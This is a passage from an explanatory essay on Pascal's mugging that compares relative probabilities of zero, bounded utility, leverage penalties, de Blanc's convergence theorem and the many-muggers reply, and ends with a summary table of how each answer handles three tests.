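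But the first two principles also lead to the opposite conclusion. In the St Petersburg game, the prize doubles each time its probability halves, so the expected value is infinite. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under any reckless theory, there is a similar gamble that is better than each of its own possible prizes. Let A and B be two independent gambles of this kind, with a small bonus added to every prize in B. By stochastic dominance, B is better than A. But every possible prize in B is finite, and A is better than any finite prize. So B is no better than A given any result of B, and by negative reflection it is no better before the result is known. Someone who accepts both principles must therefore reject fanaticism, and so must also reject background independence.

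Hájek and Jackson report that Jeffrey Russell concluded the situation is unstable, because some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it. Giving the mugger a ratio of 0 doesn't resolve the conflict, since the arguments on both sides use only positive probabilities. More elaborate numbers for payoffs don't resolve it either. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) develops hyperreal values for infinite sums but doesn't offer them as a solution to fanaticism, because large finite payoffs cause similar problems.

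### Far-fetched or merely improbable

Kaczmarek thinks participants in the debate have wrongly treated far-fetched events as merely very improbable. He compares two offers. In the first, a shifty man asks for his pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension. In the second, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for the same change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would reject the man's offer and accept the warlord's, but if both chances are tiny, a probability threshold doesn't explain why.

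His first explanation is that magic would force him to revise his best model of the world, while snow in Los Angeles would not, and neither would an improbable run of ten heads. But people are often unsure which model is best. Suppose someone finds two theories of quantum gravity equally plausible, and she has a device that will destroy the world if one is true and do nothing if the other is. Destruction would be outlandish according to one of her models, but she clearly should not switch the device on.

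Averaging how far-fetched an outcome is across the models doesn't work either. Kaczmarek constructs a case with three outcomes and three models, two with credence 0.49 each and one with credence 0.02. The outcome that is most likely under the least credible model is a compromise between the other two outcomes, so it is the least far-fetched on average, at about 98 against 102. With a cut-off of 100, the agent could ignore the other two and treat this outcome as certain.

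He therefore counts an outcome as outlandish if it happens only in models whose combined credence is tiny. By this test, the spell is outlandish but the snow is not. The test also makes it harder for a mugger to work up from a modest promise, because he must eventually claim to do something that nobody could do in any credible model. That gives Pascal a reason to put the drop at the point where the mugger starts claiming magic.

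But the test still needs a threshold for the credence in those models, which brings back the problem with the asbestos. Suppose the threshold is 0.1%, and each of a thousand disasters happens only in its own model, which has a credence of 0.01%. Every disaster then counts as outlandish, even though there is a 10% chance that one of the thousand models is true.

Martin Smith offers another criterion, on which an outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a driver killed a pedestrian on a short trip to the pharmacy, there would have to be an explanation, such as brake failure or a blackout. Drawing a marked ticket from a barrel needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to be drawn. So a driver may ignore the possibility of the accident, but the organizer of the lottery may not ignore the possibility of the death, even if it is less probable. Kaczmarek suspects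 that Smith's criterion would also permit ignoring the snow in Los Angeles. If so, the two proposals disagree about the case that was supposed to illustrate the difference.

### Far-fetchedness and possibility classes

Smith gives each outcome a whole-number rank, with 0 for the most normal. The rank of "A or B" is the lower of the two ranks, since explaining either event is enough. Possibility classes work the same way, because an event belongs to the same class as its most likely outcome. Pascal could therefore put magic in a lower class than snow or runs of heads and choose by the lexicographic rule. This would also solve a problem Kaczmarek raises for his own view. If an agent may ignore outlandish outcomes but doesn't have to, she could ignore one outlandish prize and accept another that is equally unlikely but half as large. If both prizes were in the same class, she would compare their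 sizes and take the larger.

Unlike Sklar's classes, ranks record the size of the gap between a likely hypothesis and an unlikely one, which can determine the result of an update. To find the rank of X given Y, the agent subtracts the rank of Y from the rank of "X and Y". Suppose an honest mugger has rank 2 and a dishonest one has rank 0, and an alley full of gold would have rank 0 if the mugger is honest and rank 2 if he is lying. "Honest and gold" and "dishonest and gold" then both have rank 2, and so does the gold itself. After Pascal sees the gold, both hypotheses have rank 0, so he must take both seriously. With Sklar's classes, the same update multiplies 0 by ∞ and gives *.

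The greater difficulty is that an abnormal event need not be improbable. Smith describes a damaged building with 20 supports, whose roof will fall if any one of them fails. Each support has passed its tests, so a failure would need a special explanation, and so would the collapse. Yet if each support has a 1% chance of failing and they fail independently, the roof has about an 18% chance of falling. Smith leaves this problem open. In a relative probability function, a support's failure cannot go in a lower class than everyday events, because a 1% chance is positive. The fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy cannot go in a lower class either, because it would then have to be less likely than drawing the marked ticket in *any* finite lottery, and accident statistics show that it is not.

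One function therefore cannot represent both how likely events are and how far-fetched they are. As in Smith's theory, an agent could use real-valued credences for her beliefs and a separate ranking to determine which outcomes she may ignore when making a decision. Pascal would still believe that the mugger has a 10^−16 chance of being honest, and would revise that credence in the usual way. The chain of halves would not be an objection, because his 0 would express a policy about which outcomes to consider, not a degree of belief. But he would have to defend the policy without appealing to how unlikely the mugger's honesty is.

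Such a policy is hard to frame, as an example from physics shows. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) considers the possibility that quantum theory is wrong in ways that could matter enormously for humanity. Its estimates would justify supporting research even if the credences were a thousand times smaller, unless the lesson of Pascal's mugging is to scale down the stakes drastically. The paper recommends finding a lower bound for the probability and an upper bound for the impact, and looking for other hypotheses with similar or higher expected impact, before acting on such estimates. If Pascal's policy put every departure from accepted physics in the same class as magic spells, this research would affect his choices only when his options tied on everything else.

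## Answers to Pascal's mugging that keep real-valued credences

Pascal can refuse the mugger and still use real-valued credences. He could limit how much any reward is worth to him, trust large promises less than small ones, or take into account the strange rewards he might get for refusing. If one of these answers works, he doesn't need a relative probability of 0.

### A limit on utility

Suppose extra happy days add less and less to Pascal's utility, which approaches a ceiling M without ever reaching it. One function with this shape is

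u(x) = x / (1 + x/M),

where x is the number of extra days. If M is 10^15, one day is worth almost exactly 1, and 2,000 days are worth almost exactly twice as much as 1,000. But 10^18 days are worth slightly less than 10^15. With Pascal's credence of 10^−16, the expected gain from paying is about

(10^−16 × 10^15) − 1 = −0.9,

so he should refuse. The mugger can't fix this by promising more, because no promise is worth more than 10^15.

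The ceiling M has to be low enough that, given Pascal's credence, paying isn't worthwhile. If M were 10^17, the promise would be worth about 9 × 10^16, and paying would have an expected gain of about 8. To resist threats, he also needs a floor on how bad an outcome can be. Bostrom's Pascal says that his utility has no limit, so anyone who gives this answer is rejecting his values rather than finding a mistake in his reasoning.

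The right ceiling is hard to choose. The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines an immortal agent that enjoys itself for a million years, reaches its ceiling and then starves because no further action is worth anything. With the function above, Pascal would never reach the ceiling, but after 10^17 extra days the next one would be worth only about 1/10,000 as much as the first. A ceiling that suits one lifespan may also be too low if the agent later becomes able to live much longer.

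The objection is more serious when other people's welfare is at stake. A contributor to the forum discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* finds it at least a little plausible that individuals should have bounded utility, but not at all plausible for moral choices, because the right choice today could then depend on how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt (the "Egyptology objection"). Suppose a donor applies the function above to the total number of good lives, with M equal to one million. She can save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1 in 600 chance of saving a million.

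| Good lives already lived | Gain from saving 1,000 for certain | Expected gain from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 999 | 833 |
| One million | 250 | 278 |

She should save the 1,000 in the first case and gamble in the second, though nothing she does now can affect the ancient Egyptians. This violates background independence, one of the principles in the argument for fanaticism. She could apply the limit only to the good she does herself, but then two donors with the same options might have to choose differently because one had already saved more people.

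In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. Such a view could allow Pascal to have a ceiling without requiring one.

### Credences that shrink with the promise

Bostrom's Pascal gives one credence for promises of every size. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Peter Baumann objected in 2009 that a probability independent of the promise is extremely implausible. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a Pascal who won't name a credence until he hears the promise. When the mugger presses him for a general rule, he says that the probability of receiving x promised days is

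1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

For a promise of 10^18 days, the probability is about 10^−24, so the promise is worth about a millionth of a day. Larger promises are worth no more, because the probability shrinks as fast as the promise grows.

Pascal still needs a reason to think that the probability falls like this. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that it must, because infinitely many probabilities above some positive minimum would add up to infinity. That is a good argument about events such as "he delivers exactly one day" and "he delivers exactly two days", since at most one of them can happen. But Bostrom's mugger asked whether he would keep *whatever* promise he made. An honest magician would keep any promise, so the probabilities of his keeping each possible promise do not have to add up to 1, and they can all be at least 10^−16.

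Hiller and Hasan's mugger finds another weakness. He hasn't yet said how many days he will promise, so Pascal guesses that he will promise n days with probability 1/2^n. Averaged over all values of n, the offer is worth about two billionths of a day. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who says that if he was going to promise n days, 2^n other people are silently promising the same. The factor of 2^n cancels the 1/2^n, so each value of n now contributes

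n / (10^6 × (n + 1,000)).

As n grows, this approaches one millionth, and infinitely many such terms add up to infinity. Pascal gives the story about the Boss a probability of one in 10^18, but infinity divided by 10^18 is still infinity.

Pascal can make the sum finite again by replacing x with 2^x in his rule, so that his credence falls exponentially. The mugger replies that Pascal has changed the rule only to keep his wallet, and that the Boss may have further offers. Pascal admits that he has no independent reason for the new rule, and Hiller and Hasan take seriously the charge that it is ad hoc.

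*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises a different objection to credences that fall faster than the promised reward grows. If a mugger asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once, and divides the reward to match, each small promise is much more credible. The agent may accept every small deal but reject the single large one, although the totals are the same. This is not clearly irrational, since a stranger may be able to pay small sums but not large ones, but it lets a mugger improve his chances by splitting up his offer.

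### The leverage penalty and "Pascal's Muggle"

*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) discusses a less arbitrary reason for credences to shrink, which it credits to the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can decide the fate of X others. If one person in a population of X has that power, a person picked at random has a 1/X chance of being that one. Any hypothesis that gives you such power should therefore start with a penalty of about 1/X, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty.

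Yudkowsky thinks the usual preference for simple hypotheses is not enough because, as he noted in 2007, a short program can specify a gigantic number. If a mugger promises to save a googol lives (10^100), one can reply that fully describing the mugger, his mind and his home universe would take more than 332 bits. Each bit halves the prior, which brings it below 10^−100. But if he promises to save a googolplex lives (1 followed by a googol zeros), the description would have to be about a googol bits long to lower the prior enough, and it is not that long. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the 10^18 days promised in Bostrom's version are too few to show the real difficulty, since he would give a stranger's claim to such powers a probability below 10^−18.

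Hanson's reasoning concerns power over other people, whereas Bostrom's mugger offers extra days of life to Pascal himself. We could extend the penalty by counting days instead of people. If Pascal were going to live 10^18 more days, the probability that a randomly chosen day of his life was the day of the mugging would be only about 10^−18. With a further penalty for magic, the promise would be worth much less than his wallet.

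Under the leverage penalty, no experience could convince someone that they can save a googolplex lives, an awkward consequence that gives Yudkowsky's essay its title. (In the Harry Potter books, a Muggle is a person without magic.) A mugger asks for five dollars to save a googolplex lives, and his victim refuses because the prior probability that he is telling the truth is one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky and displays himself at a console. The victim accepts that the man has strange powers, but still says that he is certainly lying about the googolplex. Overcoming that prior would take about a googol bits of evidence, more than anyone's senses could deliver. The chance that the victim's neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the experience would always be greater than one in a googolplex.

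A few days later, a colleague shows the victim some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. If the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, so those alive today could affect a googolplex lives. The penalty, which was meant to stop a fraud, therefore requires the victim to reject the equations too, however good the evidence for them.

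Yudkowsky argues that smaller stakes cause no such trouble. Suppose the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life, and its fate depends on the hundred billion people who have ever lived on Earth. He puts the prior probability of being one of them at about 10^−68, which 226 bits of evidence can overcome. Looking around a room provides more than enough evidence if only people on Earth have such experiences. The same reasoning answers an objection in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, that the penalty makes it absurdly unlikely that humanity can do anything about global warming, because a prior of one in a trillion takes only about 40 bits to overcome. The essay's other objection, that in an infinite universe everybody could affect X people, is harder to answer. Yudkowsky suggests that if the problems appear only with infinities, infinity may be at fault.

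He also found that evidence can affect the victim's decision even when it hardly affects her beliefs. Let the promise be N lives and the prior 1/N. If the hole in the sky is a billion times as likely if the mugger is honest, the probability rises to 10^9/N, and the expected number of lives saved is

(10^9/N) × N = 10^9.

She should hand over the five dollars while remaining almost certain that he is lying. The result would be the same for any larger N, so her decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the promise. Yudkowsky finds this less stupid than ignoring the hole in the sky, but is uneasy about her paying a mugger she thinks has practically no chance of being honest.

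Yudkowsky himself would question the prior. He thinks someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of 10^−100 and then sees evidence of 10^10 to 1 in its favour should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it seems or whether she miscalculated the prior, rather than settle on 10^−90. He admits that this is logically incoherent, but excuses it because people have limited computing power. By the same reasoning, someone who started with a relative probability of 0 could abandon it when the sky opened, so the excuse does not favour real-valued credences over relative probabilities.

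The leverage penalty is also not enough by itself. With a prior of exactly 1/N, a promise to save N lives is worth one life in expectation, whatever N is. A victim could then haggle the price down to a penny for N/500 lives and still expect to save one life. Worse, there are infinitely many possible promises, each worth one life in expectation, so their total expected value is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, which he thinks should make the sum finite, though he calls the problem wide open.

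### De Blanc's theorem

The difficulty with infinite sums is more general than any particular mugger. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds a whole number into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back. It has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. He makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its data. A hypothesis is computable if some program can calculate the environment's response to every input.
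- There is a computable rule that takes the number of any program on a standard list and returns a positive number. If the program represents one of these hypotheses, its probability is at least that large. The probabilities themselves need not be computable.
- The agent's utility depends on the environment's response and has no bound. More precisely, its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

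Under these assumptions, the expected utility of the new input is undefined because the sum over hypotheses does not converge. The proof constructs hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

1. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs on the list returns for the new input, ignoring programs that never finish. B grows so fast that it exceeds every computable function at infinitely many values of n.
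2. From any program that returns an answer, we can mechanically build a hypothesis that agrees with all the data so far and then gives a response whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's answer. Doing this with the program that produced B(n) gives a hypothesis with a utility of at least B(n) in size.
3. The construction is mechanical, so the second assumption gives a computable limit on how fast the probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink. B(n) exceeds the reciprocal of that limit infinitely often.
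4. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a probability times utility of at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

Bounded utility always gives a convergent sum. So for computable utility functions, given the other assumptions, expected utility converges exactly when utility is bounded.

De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), extends the result to policies for an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly. If the agent's utility is a function of its perceptions and is unbounded above in a computable way, every policy's expected utility is either undefined or infinite. If utility is also unbounded below in this way, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

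The theorem implies that paying the mugger and refusing both have undefined expected utilities for such an agent, so the calculation recommends neither. It does not show that unbounded utility is inconsistent, although an entry on the discussion site LessWrong reports that people sometimes read it that way. In his second paper, de Blanc lists several ways to avoid the result besides bounding utility. An agent could care about more than its own perceptions, as people care about their families and not only about their perceptions of them. It could also consider fewer hypotheses, or its utility could be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions were the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility would be unbounded but every policy would have a finite expected utility.

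If Yudkowsky's combined penalty works, it must violate the second assumption. To find a positive lower limit for a hypothesis's probability, one would have to run its program to see how much is at stake, and some programs on the list never finish. Assigning a relative probability of 0 to all extravagant hypotheses would violate the first assumption instead. The theorem doesn't apply to Sklar's finite outcome spaces, since a finite sum always converges, but Bostrom's mugging needs only two outcomes, so finite spaces don't rule it out.

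### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's own answer changes neither utility nor the usual decision rule. In their dialogue, a stranger points out that Pascal has considered the wild things that might happen if he pays, but not those that might happen if he refuses. One of the mugger's friends might give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days *because* he refused. This resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager, in which another god might reward those who do not wager. Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing his attention to one remote possibility and not mentioning the matching ones. Once Pascal notices them, they cancel out the offer, leaving only the loss of his wallet to consider.

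Let p be the probability that he gets the reward if he pays, and q the probability that he gets it if he refuses. If the reward is worth V and the wallet is worth 1, paying is better when

(p − q) × V > 1.

If p and q are equal, the left side is 0 and Pascal keeps his wallet. But they have to be very nearly equal. If p is 10^−16 and V is 10^18, q must be within about 1% of p. If the mugger raises V to 10^30, q must match p to about fourteen digits.

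Yudkowsky rejects this kind of answer because nothing guarantees such a precise balance. Even if the probabilities of saving and killing a huge number of people were exactly equal initially, the mugger's statement that he would *save* them would make one at least slightly more probable than the other. If the promised number were large enough, that slight difference would determine the decision.

Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's words may not help him. A being with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, while people without them often try to get wallets from strangers. The request is therefore evidence that the mugger lacks such powers. This is a good reason to lower p, but it doesn't show that p equals q. If p is slightly smaller than q, the same multiplication makes refusing enormously valuable, and Pascal should give up almost anything to make sure he refuses.

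They also say that, from his own perspective, Pascal has no reason to give one set of remote possibilities more expected value than the other. But having no reason to think that p is larger or smaller than q is different from having a reason to think that they are equal. If he knows only that the difference is small, a large V leaves him unable to decide, as it did with the soup and the bread.

### Three tests

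The mugging alone doesn't distinguish these answers from a relative probability of 0, since all of them can imply that Pascal should refuse. A second test is a lottery with a known tiny chance. Pascal gives up one happy day for a ticket. A machine then tosses a fair coin 53 times, and if every toss lands heads, he gets 10^18 happy days. The chance of this is about 1.1 × 10^−16. Suppose he knows the coin and the prize are genuine. Without a limit on utility, the ticket has an expected gain of about 110 happy days.

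With a ceiling of 10^15, Pascal declines the ticket for the same reason he refuses the mugger: the prize is worth at most 0.11 days in expectation. Under the other answers, he can buy it. A credence that shrinks as the promise grows reflects doubt that someone will deliver, and he has no such doubt here. The many-muggers reply doesn't apply because buying a ticket adds a definite chance of winning, and declining adds no matching chance. Hiller and Hasan likewise think drivers should count a slight risk of worsening the climate, since driving is more likely to make it worse than better. Giving magic a relative probability of 0 doesn't stop Pascal from buying the ticket either, just as it didn't stop him from trading with the devil.

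In practice, it may be impossible to know that such a lottery is genuine. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal says that if he saw even fifty heads in a row, he would worry that he had gone mad or was living in a faulty simulation. The chance of a prize would then depend on strange possibilities like those in the mugging.

The third test is whether evidence can change Pascal's decision. Suppose again that the mugger fills the alley with gold, which is a trillion times as likely if he will keep his promise as if he won't.

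- With a ceiling of 10^15, Pascal's credence rises from 10^−16 to 10^−4, and the promise is worth about 10^11 days. He pays.
- With Hiller and Hasan's first rule, his credence rises from 10^−24 to 10^−12, and the promise is worth about a million days. He pays. If his credence had instead halved with each promised day, he would need about 10^18 bits of evidence. At a million bits a second, that would take more than 30,000 years.
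- On the many-muggers view, the gold matters only if it raises p more than q. A mugger who displays his powers while asking for payment probably does this, and a difference of just over 10^−18 is enough.
- With a relative probability of 0, the ratio stays at 0, as before, and he keeps his wallet.

The table gives the results, with ordinary expected utility in the first row for comparison.

| Answer | Bostrom's mugging | Known lottery | Can the gold change his mind? |
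|---|---|---|---|
| None (unbounded utility, credence of 10^−16) | Pay | Buy | He already pays |
| Utility with a ceiling of 10^15 | Refuse | Decline | Yes |
| Credence that falls in proportion to the promise | Refuse | Buy | Yes |
| Many muggers | Refuse, if p and q nearly match | Buy | Yes, if it favours paying |
| Relative probability of 0 | Refuse | Buy | No |

A credence that falls in proportion to the promise gives the same verdicts as a relative probability of 0 in the first two tests and does better in the third. The relative probability of 0 does better against the Boss. She can add any finite number of people to back a promise, and their combined chance of delivering is still 0 relative to everyday outcomes, so Pascal never needs a steeper rule. But he would also have to refuse even if every one of them filled an alley with gold.
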